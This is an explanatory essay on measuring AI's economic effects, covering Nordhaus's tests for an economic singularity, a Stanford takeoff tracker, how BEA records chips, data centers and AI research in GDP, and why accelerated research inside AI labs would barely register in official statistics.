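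### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Growth is a late and noisy sign, so it makes sense to ask what else would change in a takeoff. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, an earlier version of the 2021 paper, answers this with a growth model. The crucial quantity is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers can replace labor with capital such as computers. If it is above 1, producers respond to better and cheaper capital by using so much more of it that its share of income rises. If α is capital's share, then

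growth of output = α × (growth of capital's quality + growth of its quantity) + (1 − α) × growth of labor

As α approaches 1, capital produces nearly everything, including more and better capital, so the slow growth of labor no longer limits output and growth keeps accelerating. If the elasticity is below 1, α falls toward zero and labor limits growth however good computers become. Nordhaus simulates an elasticity of 1.25, with capital improving by 10 percent a year and a constant workforce, and growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. Wages also grow very fast, even though workers' share of total income shrinks toward zero.

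He derives six tests from this and applies them to US data:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor above 1? | Ambiguous. Estimates are close to 1 |
| Is productivity growth rising? | No |
| Is capital's share of income rising? | Yes, slowly |
| Is the ratio of capital to output rising faster and faster? | No |
| Is information capital a growing share of all capital? | Yes, slowly |
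| Do industries outside information technology show fast productivity gains that errors in measuring technology would explain? | No |

Nordhaus defines the singularity as growth above 20 percent a year, a rate that annualized growth also exceeded in the third quarter of 2020. In his simulation, growth reaches that rate when capital's share passes 80 percent. If capital's share keeps rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, roughly its pace since 2000, he projects that it will reach 80 percent around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to reach that level. From these projections, he concludes that the singularity is not near.

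The straight-line projection is the weak point because it assumes nothing will speed up, and people disagree about whether anything will. In Nordhaus's own simulation, growth follows a steepening curve, so today's slow trend is compatible with a much earlier date than the projection gives. The 80 percent threshold also depends on his model. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, growth reaches 15 percent when capital's share is only 55 percent.

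### Stanford's Takeoff Tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab launched its Takeoff Tracker in June 2026 and has since renamed it the Transformation Tracker. It keeps Nordhaus's tests of productivity growth, capital's share and information capital. The lab dropped his elasticity test because good estimates are hard to maintain, and it hopes to add a measure of unrecorded productivity gains later. It also dropped the ratio of capital to output. Nordhaus expects that ratio to rise, but the lab thinks it could eventually fall because each unit of capital would produce more and more. Nordhaus also expects interest rates to fall, while the lab expects them to rise.

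The tracker has 12 indicators, and the lab rates each one as follows:

1. It arranges the indicator so that a rise points toward a takeoff. For a share *p*, such as capital's share of income, it uses log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which has no upper or lower limit.
2. It fits a straight-line trend to data from about 1997 to 2019. The model allows the departures from trend to persist from one period to the next.
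3. It uses this model to simulate many alternative histories and refits the model to each of them, which takes account of uncertainty about the true trend.
4. From each refitted model it simulates values for the years after 2019. It centers them on the trend's 2010 value, as if the indicator had stopped trending in that year.
5. It compares a one-year average of the actual data with the same average in the simulations. A value at or above the 95th percentile is strong evidence, and one between the 80th and 95th is mild evidence. At or below the 20th percentile the evidence is contradictory, and anything else is neutral.

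The ratings of July 1, 2026 were:

| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of private nonresidential fixed assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output; growth in labor productivity; growth in total factor productivity; growth in energy use; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |
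| Contradictory | None |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab sees no decisive evidence of a transformation in its *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). In May, it rated two indicators strong, three mild and seven neutral. In the July ratings, real interest rates moved from neutral to mild. Those ratings came before the strong growth figures for the third quarter.

All three measures of output and productivity growth are rated neutral, but that is only weak evidence against a modest speed-up. With *s* at 3, a four-quarter average of productivity growth counts as strong evidence if it is about 2.5 points above the 2010 trend, and as mild evidence if it is about 1.3 points above. The lab's fitted models will give somewhat different thresholds. A real 1-point rise would reach the strong threshold only about one time in six, while a 10-point rise would reach it almost immediately.

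If nothing had changed since 2010, an average of 2.4 of the 12 indicators would still be at or above the 80th percentile by chance, and 0.6 at or above the 95th. The actual counts, six and two, are higher, but the indicators overlap, so they are not independent evidence. Much has also changed since 2010 for reasons that have little to do with AI.

### What a rising capital share shows

The use of 2010 as the baseline largely explains why capital's share rates as strong evidence. At Nordhaus's 0.47 points a year, the share would be about 7.5 points above its 2010 level by 2026 without any acceleration. The lab deliberately chose 2010 because it wants a trend that persists to count as evidence, and its notes describe the share as continuing a long-running upward trend. The rating therefore shows that capital's share is high compared with 2010, but not whether it has started to rise faster.

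A higher capital share also doesn't have to mean that machines are replacing workers. Nordhaus measures it as all income except labor compensation, which includes depreciation, mineral royalties and the income of the self-employed, some of which is pay for their work. He cites economists who attribute much of the rise to housing or measurement error, and he treats his figures as an upper bound. Greater market power could also raise profits at the expense of wages. Most of these explanations long predate generative AI.

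A rise in capital's share of income would be much better evidence if it were much faster than Nordhaus's trend. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, the share goes from 40 to 55 percent in about four years, or nearly 4 percentage points a year. That is eight times Nordhaus's trend and would be hard to explain by housing or self-employment.

Seeing the rise in the right industries would also help. The tracker follows one dollar spent on electronics back through the whole supply chain and adds up the part that goes to the owners of capital. If machines were starting to build machines with little human labor, this figure should climb toward 100 percent. So far it is flat or falling slightly.

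## How do the national accounts record spending on chips, data centers, software and AI models?

Several of the Takeoff Tracker's indicators, such as the share of software and research in business assets, go up whenever companies spend more on AI, whether or not the spending pays off. The effect on GDP is less predictable, because $100 of AI spending can add $100 or nothing, depending on what a company buys and where it comes from.

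### Four purchases

| A purchase of $100 | How BEA records it | What it adds to GDP at the time |
|---|---|---|
| An imported AI chip for a data center | Equipment investment, and an import | Nothing |
| A data center building | Investment in structures | $100, minus any imported materials |
| A firm's subscription to an AI service | Intermediate input | Nothing directly |
| Training a new AI model | Research investment | $100, minus any imported inputs |

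When a data center company imports an AI chip for $100, BEA adds $100 to equipment investment and subtracts $100 as an import, so GDP does not change. If an American factory instead imports the chip and builds it into a server that it sells for $150, the chip is an intermediate input, so investment rises by the server's $150 price, imports rise by $100, and GDP rises by the $50 that the factory added.

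Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but factories abroad make most of them. If $40 of the $100 import price pays for the design, that $40 is US production, and the accounts should record it as an export of services to the foreign manufacturer. Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) warn in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* that the official figures may miss some of this income. If they missed all of it in this example, measured GDP would be $40 too low.

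A data center building adds much more to GDP per dollar because construction is local work. In September 2025, BEA began listing data centers separately in its detailed tables on investment in structures (BEA 2025). The new series leaves out the servers, which cost more than the building, and includes data centers that have little to do with AI. According to Carpinelli and colleagues, installing a rack of 72 advanced AI chips costs about $4.5 million, including land, building, power and cooling, and the rack itself accounts for about two thirds of that. BEA records the servers under "computers and peripheral equipment", together with ordinary office computers.

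The subscription works like the AI service that the law firm bought in the first section. *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*, by BEA economists (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025), gives a similar example. A software company pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator and sells a custom program for $100. The customer's purchase counts as investment, so GDP rises by $100, of which $25 is value added by the AI provider and $75 by the software company. If the code generator makes the programmers much faster, the gain should appear in the software company's profits, where nobody can tell it apart from other gains.

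How BEA records model training depends on how the company reports it. Suppose an AI company spends $70 on cloud computing and $30 on researchers' pay to train a model. If BEA counts this as research, the company has produced a $100 asset for its own use, which BEA values at cost because it has no market price. The cloud provider adds $70 of value, assuming it buys nothing from other firms, and the AI company adds $30. If BEA counts the training as an ordinary running cost, it treats the $70 of computing as an intermediate input and records no asset. The AI company's value added is then minus $70, which cancels the cloud provider's $70, so the training run adds nothing to GDP.

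BEA estimates research investment mainly from the National Science Foundation's surveys. Estevão writes that companies often expense training costs in their own accounts instead of treating them as investment, but an expensed training run still counts as investment in BEA's figures if the company reports it as research in those surveys. Carpinelli and colleagues list a training run on a rented cloud as research investment, provided that the company records it as research. Small experimental runs clearly qualify. The final run that produces a commercial model is easier to mistake for a production cost, while answering customers' queries afterward is a production cost.

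### Why investment grows faster than GDP

The usual formula for GDP is

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

BEA subtracts imports when calculating GDP only because the other components already include them, and without the subtraction US GDP would include foreign production. Buying a Taiwanese chip therefore does not reduce American output, though news reports often imply that it does by saying imports "drag down" growth.

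GDP calculations subtract an unusually large amount for AI equipment because so much of it is imported. According to Carpinelli and colleagues' figures, imports of computers and parts are worth more than half of all US investment in information-processing equipment. In the first quarter of 2025, real investment in computers grew at an annualized rate of 104 percent and computer imports at 236 percent. Many of the servers come from Mexico and Vietnam. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) cites an estimate by Michael Waugh of the Minneapolis Fed that AI-related products made up 23 percent of US imports in 2025, up from 15 percent in 2023. About half of that was computer hardware, and the rest included networking gear, electrical equipment and cooling systems.

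The third quarter of 2026 shows the same pattern. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey 2026) reports from the advance estimate that business investment grew at a 12.7 percent rate, the fastest since 2020, with computers up 37.4 percent and software up 9.6 percent. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker 2026) reports that real imports rose at a 19.7 percent rate, mostly because of chips and related products. In its second estimate, BEA put growth in private domestic demand, which includes spending on imports, at 5.8 percent, while GDP grew 4.3 percent.

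An imported server can still raise GDP later, once a data center sells computing with it. One rack costs $4.5 million to install and about $0.2 million a year to run. At the big cloud companies' listed prices it rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year, so it pays for itself in less than a year if fully rented. Carpinelli and colleagues infer that sales of AI services could soon add about as much to GDP as the investment did.

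This depends on their assumption that final users buy a large share of the computing, whereas Korinek and McKelvey think most AI production is intermediate. The two views differ less than they seem to, because computing that AI companies rent for research counts as a final purchase. But that part of the revenue comes from AI companies' research budgets, so it is weak evidence that AI is useful to the rest of the economy. Listed prices may also be well above what large customers pay.

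### How much AI spending has added to growth

Estimates for 2025 and 2026 vary a lot, partly because imports arrive unevenly. The table gives contributions to annualized GDP growth in percentage points.

| Quarter | Before subtracting imports | After subtracting imports | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | About 1.4 | 0.3 | Carpinelli and colleagues |
| Second quarter of 2025 | About 0.8 | 0.6 | Carpinelli and colleagues |
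| Third quarter of 2025 | About 0.2 | 0.2 | Carpinelli and colleagues |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.75 | 0.14 | Federal Reserve staff |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1.18 | 0.73 | Federal Reserve staff |

The before-imports figures for the first three quarters are rough conversions. Carpinelli and colleagues report how much information-processing equipment and software contributed to growth in private fixed investment. Private fixed investment is about 18 percent of GDP, so I multiplied their figures by 0.18 to get the contribution to GDP growth. The three quarters average 0.8 percentage points before subtracting imports and just under 0.4 after. The St. Louis Fed's estimate for the same period, which CFO Dive reports as 0.97 points, is close to the before-imports average and above the 0.81 points that technology investment added in 2000, at the height of the internet boom.

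Failing to subtract imports can make AI look like the only source of economic growth. The economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of the growth in US demand in the first half of 2025. After subtracting imports, Carpinelli and colleagues find that consumer spending contributed more to growth than technology investment did in each of the first three quarters.

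The Federal Reserve staff estimates come from Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, with the quarterly numbers as Axios reports them. Soto and colleagues add up four kinds of investment: software, data centers, power facilities, and computers and related equipment. Apart from a small correction for compounding, they calculate each contribution as

contribution = share of GDP in the previous quarter × 4 × growth in the quarter

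If computers are 1 percent of GDP and real spending on them grows 8 percent in a quarter, they contribute 0.01 × 4 × 8, or 0.32 percentage points, to annualized GDP growth.

They then subtract only a share of net imports of computers and parts, because households buy some of those computers. The share is capital goods imports divided by the sum of capital goods and consumer goods imports. If the country imports $300 billion of capital goods and $200 billion of consumer goods, they subtract 60 percent of net computer imports. This is probably too little. The recent growth in computer imports has come largely from servers, which households do not buy, so the share subtracted from the increase should be close to 100 percent.

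Power facilities serve factories and homes as well as data centers, and much software has nothing to do with AI, so counting all spending on them overstates AI's contribution. Some researchers instead extend the trend from before 2023 and count only spending above it, but the old trend becomes a poorer guide each year. Soto and colleagues leave out networking equipment, which data centers need, because BEA's category also includes mobile phones and broadcasting equipment. They also leave out imports of that equipment.

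A wider definition of AI imports gives a much lower result. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), Chinn counts only computers and software as AI investment, and subtracts imports of both computers and semiconductors. For the third quarter of 2026, the investment and imports are about equal, so the net contribution is close to zero. His total is lower partly because it omits data center buildings, which are mostly domestic production, and subtracts chips that end up in cars and appliances.

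Inventories may lower it further. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), using the advance estimate, attributes most of the pickup in growth from the second quarter to a rise in inventories. Any imported chips in those inventories would count as AI imports in Chinn's breakdown but not as AI investment, because nobody had installed them yet.

Measuring production instead of spending gives a higher figure. Carpinelli and colleagues find that value added in technology industries contributed about 0.5 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second, compared with 0.3 and 0.6 from net investment. Value added automatically excludes imports and includes the services that existing data centers sell, but it also includes much ordinary computing work, so it is too broad a measure of AI.

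None of these methods estimates how much slower the economy would have grown without AI. Data center builders might otherwise have built something else. Baker notes that investment in other structures has fallen since the start of 2025, and that businesses in parts of the country cannot find construction workers. Housing construction fell at a 3.3 percent rate in the third quarter of 2026, which Rainey blames on data centers and Baker on mortgage rates. But Baker also thinks gains in AI-related stocks have led richer households to spend more, which would add to growth. The accounting leaves out both effects, and it is not obvious which is larger.

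### Which intangibles count as investment

BEA once counted a company's software purchases as intermediate inputs, like electricity, and did not treat research as an asset either. It has since widened its definition of investment to include both, roughly in step with the System of National Accounts, the international standard for compiling GDP.

| International standard | Asset added | US adoption | Wait |
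|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Software | 1999 | 6 years |
| 2008 | Research and development | 2013 | 5 years |
| 2025 | Data that organizations produce for their own use | 2028 (planned) | 3 years |

Other countries follow their own schedules. Members of the European Union, for example, mostly switched to the 2008 standard in 2014.

Under the new rule, spending on collecting and storing data will count as investment instead of an expense if the data is used for years. Arora (2026), BEA's director, gives the example of a manufacturer that uses data from its machines' sensors to predict breakdowns and check quality for years, just as a farmer uses a tractor for years. The rule should also cover some of the work that AI companies put into building datasets, if they use the data for more than a year. BEA researchers have produced experimental estimates of this investment for 1997 to 2024 and used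 them to recalculate the sources of productivity growth since 2002.

Changes like this raise the level of GDP much more than its growth rate. Quartz's *The plan to make GDP even murkier* gives an estimate of up to 3 percent for the increase in GDP from the 2013 change, which also covered films and other artistic works. BEA recalculates earlier decades at the same time, so the change does not appear as a jump in the data. If investment in data came to 1 percent of GDP and grew 10 percentage points a year faster than everything else, counting it would add only 0.1 percentage points to annual growth.

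A new international standard takes longer to arrive than countries take to adopt it. The last three standards came 15 and 17 years apart. If the next one takes as long, an AI-related asset that the 2025 standard missed would not be recognized internationally until about 2040, and would take a few more years to enter US GDP. BEA can add the asset sooner on its own, but its figures would then be harder to compare with other countries'.

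Much of what companies spend to make AI useful still doesn't count as investment under any of these rules. Suppose a hospital buys an AI scheduling system for $1 million, and its staff spend $5 million worth of working time learning it and redesigning the wards' routines around it. The national accounts record the software as investment but the $5 million as an ordinary running cost, even though the new routines may last longer than the software. Leaving out this investment can make productivity look too low early in a technology's spread and too high later, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve.

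### Why BEA cannot isolate AI

BEA builds its industry figures from supply and use tables, which show who produces each product and who buys it. The tables have thousands of product categories, but none contains only AI. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* therefore had to estimate AI's effects indirectly, and its results were less robust under different assumptions about when AI became widespread.

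Highfill and colleagues propose a satellite account for AI, a supplementary set of figures like those BEA publishes for tourism and the digital economy. BEA would pick the product categories that contain AI, use outside data to estimate AI's share of each, and then calculate output, value added, jobs and pay by industry. They suggest starting with chip manufacturing, software, computer and data services, and research. It is an open question whether to include data center construction, which would change the total considerably.

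Estimating the shares is the hard part:

- Trade statistics list dozens of kinds of semiconductor but mix AI chips with others. Chip companies' financial reports are more specific, but may not separate US production from foreign production.
- For software, BEA could use the number of data scientists and similar workers as a rough guide, though many of them do other work.
- The National Science Foundation asked businesses about AI research for 2019, and 2,590 companies reported some. It has not asked consistently since.
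- No official price index covers AI products specifically, so BEA would probably have to buy price data from private firms.

A satellite account often takes years to develop and usually needs money from Congress or another agency. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak write in *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (2026) that better government surveys would take "many years" to set up and produce usable data.

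In June 2026 Arora (2026) announced that BEA would release experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy before the end of the year, covering data center construction, algorithm development and energy use, among other things. BEA (2026) had not announced their release on its blog by September 1. Britain's ONS is also working on how to measure AI, and sets out its approach in *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*. Brookings' *Counting AI* goes further, proposing separate figures for AI capital and services and for how AI changes the way workers and households spend their time. Until those figures exist, it suggests an index that combines surveys with usage data from AI companies.

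A satellite account would show how much AI the country produces. It would not show how much AI helps the firms that use it.

### Why a building boom is weak evidence of higher productivity

Heavy investment shows that companies expect AI to be profitable, and they may be right. But a new data center adds to GDP even if it stands empty.

Spending on servers adds to GDP growth only when it rises, so the timing of the boost is a poor guide to how useful AI is. Suppose companies spend $100 billion on American-made servers in one year and $150 billion in each of the next two, with constant prices. Server investment adds $50 billion to GDP growth in the second year and nothing in the third, even though more servers are running by then. If spending falls back to $100 billion in the fourth year, it subtracts $50 billion from GDP growth, while the stock of servers may still be growing. An investment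 boom can therefore be mistaken for a gain from using AI, and a slowdown in investment could hide a real gain.

GDP also doesn't subtract wear and obsolescence. A server that costs $100, lasts four years and earns $30 a year from final users adds $30 a year to GDP, but $25 of that only replaces the server's lost value. Carpinelli and colleagues expect the net gain from AI data centers to be much smaller than the gross gain because companies have to replace the equipment so often.

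Total factor productivity is a better guide because it subtracts the contribution of capital, but an investment boom can lower it. An idle imported server adds to the country's measured capital but not to its output, so the economy appears to get less from its resources.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) document a sharp rise in data center investment but find that AI's effect on national productivity still appears small. They think the recent pickup in productivity growth mostly began before generative AI spread.

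## Why would faster research inside an AI company barely show in GDP?

BEA can record an AI company's spending on servers fairly well, but it has much more trouble measuring what the company's researchers achieve. A company that develops a model for its own use never sells the research, so the research has no market price and BEA values it at what it cost. If AI makes the researchers far more productive on the same budget, the recorded value stays the same.

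### Valuing research without a price

BEA uses market prices where it can. But most research stays inside the firm that does it, and every project is different, so statisticians can't track the price of one product from year to year. Crawford, Lee and colleagues (2014) explain in *Measuring R&D in the National Economic Accounting System* that BEA instead adds up the costs of production: pay, materials, and the use of equipment and buildings.

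BEA treats own-account software, which a firm writes for its own use, in the same way. Investment in it came to $97 billion in 2024, according to BEA's *Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products* (2025). For this software, BEA has to estimate even the costs. According to its *Concepts and Methods of the U.S. National Income and Product Accounts* (2021), BEA multiplies the number of programmers and systems analysts in each industry by their average wage and halves the result, on the assumption that they spend half their time on new or improved software. It then adds benefits and other inputs in proportion to pay, taking the ratio for other inputs mainly from the Economic Census, which is conducted every five years.

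This method could badly underestimate own-account software if AI replaces programmers. Suppose banks replace half of their programmers with AI agents that cost just as much. The banks would spend as much on software as before and may well get more of it, but BEA's estimate of their own-account software would fall by about half and stay too low until a new census changed the ratio. BEA's quarterly estimates have a similar problem, because BEA extrapolates them from employment in four computer-related industries.

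BEA has another way to value things that companies make for themselves. It values a new film at the income it expects the film to earn, less selling costs, discounted at 7 percent a year after inflation. By that method, an AI model that cost $1 billion to train would count as $3 billion of investment if its expected income, after the same adjustments, was $3 billion. But forecasts of what a model will earn would be little better than guesses, and a model the company uses only internally has no sales to forecast.

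### How BEA builds the price indexes

To get real investment, BEA has to divide spending by a price index, even though nobody has observed any prices. For business research, it starts with the cost of inputs, giving 60 percent of the weight to costs in the research services industry and 40 percent to costs in all private industries. Wages made up about 60 percent of those costs in 2012, and materials, depreciation and other expenses made up the rest.

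An index of input costs alone would rule out any change in productivity. If researchers discovered twice as much for the same pay, BEA would record the same amount of real research. BEA therefore subtracts the growth of total factor productivity in the private nonfarm economy, as BLS measures it:

growth of research price = (0.6 × growth of research services costs) + (0.4 × growth of all private industries' costs) − growth of total factor productivity

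The resulting price index rose by about 2 percent a year, according to Crawford and colleagues. An earlier experimental BEA index, based on the prices of what research-intensive industries sell, fell on average, so even the direction of the price trend depends on the method.

The productivity adjustment is an average for the whole private economy, so the research price index would reflect a fivefold gain in AI research only if productivity across that economy also rose about fivefold. The adjustment is also somewhat circular, because BLS calculates total factor productivity from BEA's output figures, in which BEA has already valued own-account research at cost. A gain inside AI labs therefore doesn't affect the adjustment until it raises the output of something people buy.

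For own-account software BEA uses a mixture. Strassner and Wasshausen (2021), in *BEA Deflators for Information and Communications Technology Goods and Services*, report that since 2003 BEA has given a 25 percent weight to the price of packaged software, which has a market price, and 75 percent to an index of programmers' wages and other input costs. In 2018 it added a productivity adjustment to the second part:

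growth of own-account software price = (0.25 × growth of packaged software price) + 0.75 × (growth of input costs − productivity adjustment)

The adjustment averages about 1.5 percentage points a year for 1997–2006 and 0.8 points for 2007–2017. For the later period, BEA used its judgment to combine the BLS economy-wide figure with its own estimate for custom software. It applies a similar mix to research by software publishers and computer systems designers, so this formula may apply to many AI companies.

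To improve its price index, BEA bought data on more than 8,000 software projects from 2006 to 2013, including each program's size in "function points", a standard measure of how much a program does. In preliminary results, prices fell by 10 to 25 percent a year, while the official index rose by about 1 percent. BEA tested dozens of models but found all of them too volatile to use. It instead adopted a smaller adjustment, which changed the average trend for 1997–2017 from a rise of 1.0 percent a year to a fall of 0.1 percent.

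That correction is small compared with what the project data suggested, and outside researchers have similar doubts. *Enterprise Information and Communications Technology Software* (2023) argues that statisticians have consistently understated how fast business software gets cheaper. Fleming (2024) reports that the official software price index fell 1.8 percent a year from 2007 to 2022 and cites research that questions the method.

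Recent figures for real investment in own-account software follow spending closely. Between 2020 and 2024, spending rose 29 percent, and BEA's *Real Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products* (2025) shows a rise of 36 percent in real terms. This implies that the price fell by only about 5 percent over four years in which AI coding assistants came into wide use. The main price index changes BEA announced for its September 2026 update all concern consumer spending.

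### The same $10 billion, two years running

Suppose an AI company spends $10 billion on research in each of two years, and in the second year AI makes each dollar five times as productive. Input costs rise by 3 percent and total factor productivity in the wider economy rises by 1 percent, so BEA's research price index rises by 2 percent. Real investment in the second year is then $10 billion divided by 1.02, or about $9.8 billion.

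Dividing the $10 billion by 1.03 to remove the rise in costs, then multiplying by five, gives the amount of research the company actually did, which is $48.5 billion in first-year prices. Research nearly quintupled that year, but BEA recorded a 2 percent fall.

| | Spending | Real investment that BEA records | Research done, in first-year prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | $10 billion | $10.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
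| Second year, same budget | $10 billion | $9.8 billion | $48.5 billion |
| Second year, $4 billion less on staff | $6 billion | $5.9 billion | $29.1 billion |
| Second year, $5 billion more on computing | $15 billion | $14.7 billion | $72.8 billion |

Using the software formula would make little difference. If that index fell by 0.1 percent, as it did on average in 1997–2017, BEA would record $10.01 billion for the same budget.

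Suppose the company initially spends $5 billion on pay and $5 billion on rented computing, then lays off four fifths of its researchers. BEA records 41 percent less research, even though the company does almost three times as much as before. The company's value added, which here is just its payroll, falls from $5 billion to $1 billion, and GDP is $4 billion lower until the laid-off researchers find other work. Value added per researcher stays the same because both value added and the number of researchers fell by four fifths, so the remaining researchers look no more productive than before.

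More spending on computing raises recorded investment and adds as much as $5 billion to GDP, minus any imported inputs. But BEA would record the same increase even if the company's research had not become more productive.

The official figures may also miss part of the extra computing. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that US spending on AI computing grew by 142 percent in 2025 while the amount of computing grew by 214 percent, so a dollar bought about 30 percent more computing. BEA's research index depends mostly on wages and would reflect little of that gain.

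Early figures are even rougher. For the advance estimate, BEA projects business research from its recent trend. For the next two estimates, it uses the services survey and the quarterly reports of publicly traded companies. If the AI company is privately held, BEA has no quarterly report from it and may have to wait for the National Science Foundation's annual survey. That survey collects data on spending, as Highfill and colleagues note, so it would not show the fivefold gain either.

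### From an internal model to GDP

If the faster research produces a much better model, only the company's own staff use it at first. The cost of running it is part of the research budget, and BEA records it as research spending.

GDP first reflects the improvement when the company releases the model and somebody pays more for it than for the old one. Say annual sales rise by $5 billion, with $1 billion from American households, $1 billion from foreign customers and $3 billion from American firms, and nobody buys less of anything else. The $2 billion from households and foreign customers adds to GDP right away, minus any imported inputs. The $3 billion from firms buys an intermediate input, so it counts only through what they produce with the model. If they produce an extra $6 billion of final goods and services, GDP rises by another $6 billion. If they only save labor, GDP gains little at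 first.

In the good case GDP is $8 billion higher, or about 0.03 percent of an economy of roughly $31 trillion. It would take nearly 40 such releases to add one percent. If the company doesn't raise its prices, sales may not grow much, and the gain in measured GDP then depends on whether statisticians adjust price indexes for the better quality.

The productivity statistics also record the gain late. BEA has entered the research as an asset worth about $10 billion, though it was worth nearly five times that at first-year prices. Once the model starts earning money, the recorded assets are too small to account for the extra output, so the difference appears as total factor productivity growth in the year of the sales. An economist using these data would date the breakthrough to the model's release or later, and might credit it to the customers.

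Now suppose the company uses the model only to build the next one. If each of three successive models multiplies research productivity by five, research ends up 125 times as productive as at the start. If the company's budget stayed constant, BEA would still record about $10 billion a year.

The model could affect GDP indirectly if the company used it to make something else for sale, such as a new drug. BEA would record the drug's sales. If the company used the model to trade shares, most of the profit would be capital gains, which GDP excludes.

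### How large is AI research compared with the economy?

Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the computing used for AI research and training in the United States was worth about $110 billion in 2025. They use data centers' electricity use to work out how many hours the chips ran, then multiply by rental prices to get $219 billion for all AI computing. They assume that half of it went to research and training, because companies disclose very little about how they divide their computing. If the true share was between one third and two thirds, the figure would be between $73 billion and $146 billion. These figures don't include researchers' pay.

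The central estimate is about 0.35 percent of GDP, or about 8 percent of US investment in information processing equipment and software. That investment was $1,381 billion in 2025, according to BEA's *Private fixed investment* (2026).

Even with perfect measurement, a sector of this size would have a limited effect on GDP. Suppose all of this research became five times as productive in one year. At the old prices, output would rise by four times $110 billion, or $440 billion, which is 1.4 percent of GDP. At the new prices, each unit of research costs a fifth as much, so the same increase is worth $88 billion, or 0.3 percent. BEA's formula for real GDP takes the geometric mean of the growth factors at old and new prices, which gives growth of about 0.85 percent.

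That would be a large contribution from such a small sector, but it is less than the 1.2 points by which BEA typically revises a quarter's annualized growth. It would also happen only once unless research productivity kept rising at the same pace. Under BEA's current methods, the contribution would be close to zero.

A similar calculation can be done for past research progress. Korinek and McKelvey count spending on AI research as the national accounts do, but adjust it for better algorithms, which cut the computing needed to train a model of given performance by about two thirds a year. On that basis, the real output of US training computing grew almost ninefold in 2025, while spending on it grew about 2.4-fold. Using their output figure instead of spending in BEA's formula would have added roughly half a percentage point to GDP growth in 2025. This assumes that BEA counts all training as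 research and that savings in computing fairly measure the value of research. The second assumption is a big one, since a model that takes less computing to train isn't necessarily more useful.

### What the companies say about their own research

The fivefold gain is only an illustration, and the public evidence so far suggests a smaller one. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised the work. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, which may not measure their own contribution accurately.

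Claude's share of the work rose strikingly over six months, but that share doesn't directly measure the gain in speed. If Claude's 26 percent took no human time and the rest took as long as before, the same staff could do about 1.35 times as much work, or 1/(1 − 0.26). A fivefold gain would require a share of 80 percent. The true gain could be larger than 1.35 because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller if some of what Claude does is work that nobody would otherwise have done.

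Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, because its internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing and organizational investment. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes.

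A steady index is weaker evidence than it looks. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress would slow without extra help, and AI may have provided some of that help. In an interview published on November 29, the Google DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026). His remark may be consistent with the October finding, but it was a judgment unaccompanied by a comparable measurement.

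To correct its figures, BEA would need to know how much research the companies get for each dollar. Neither Anthropic's share of work nor Google DeepMind's index provides that.

People in the AI industry are often surprised by how ordinary the economic data look. The newsletter Import AI, whose writer works in AI, calls it impossible to reconcile the technology's capabilities with "the economy staying normal". One reader replied that GDP is a trailing indicator, so it was never going to give a warning. That is true of products on sale, whose effects show up in GDP late. But BEA will not add the missing productivity from internal research even when it revises GDP with better data, because those data also measure costs.

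### Would revenue, hiring, wages or share prices give it away?

A large research acceleration ought to be hard to hide, because the company would have better products to sell, its researchers would be worth more, and investors would want a share of the profits. Analysts can follow all of these without waiting for BEA's statistics.

Revenue is probably the most useful of them once a model is on sale. If a company's annual sales go from $10 billion to $20 billion, investors will notice, although the increase is only 0.03 percent of GDP. But sales can double because customers have started using an older model, even if research has not sped up. Competition can also hold revenue down while models improve quickly. Import AI quotes Korinek and McKelvey's explanation that prices for a given level of capability fall almost as fast as quality-adjusted output rises. Revenue also provides no information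 about a model that the company has not released.

An AI company might need fewer researchers because AI does their work, or want more because each of them can direct a large team of AI agents. Neither change would be visible in national job figures, since a few thousand researchers are a tiny share of about 160 million jobs. The company's own headcount would be more informative, but only to someone who already knew whether faster research would raise or lower it.

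Pay is a better sign, because a company has little reason to raise it sharply unless its researchers have become more valuable or harder to replace. But competition for the same few people could also push pay up, even if research had not sped up. If the company in the example raised pay by half, its research spending would go from $10 billion to $12.5 billion. BEA would record most of that increase as additional real research, because one company hardly affects the average wage. If wages rose by half throughout the economy, BEA would treat most of the extra pay as inflation.

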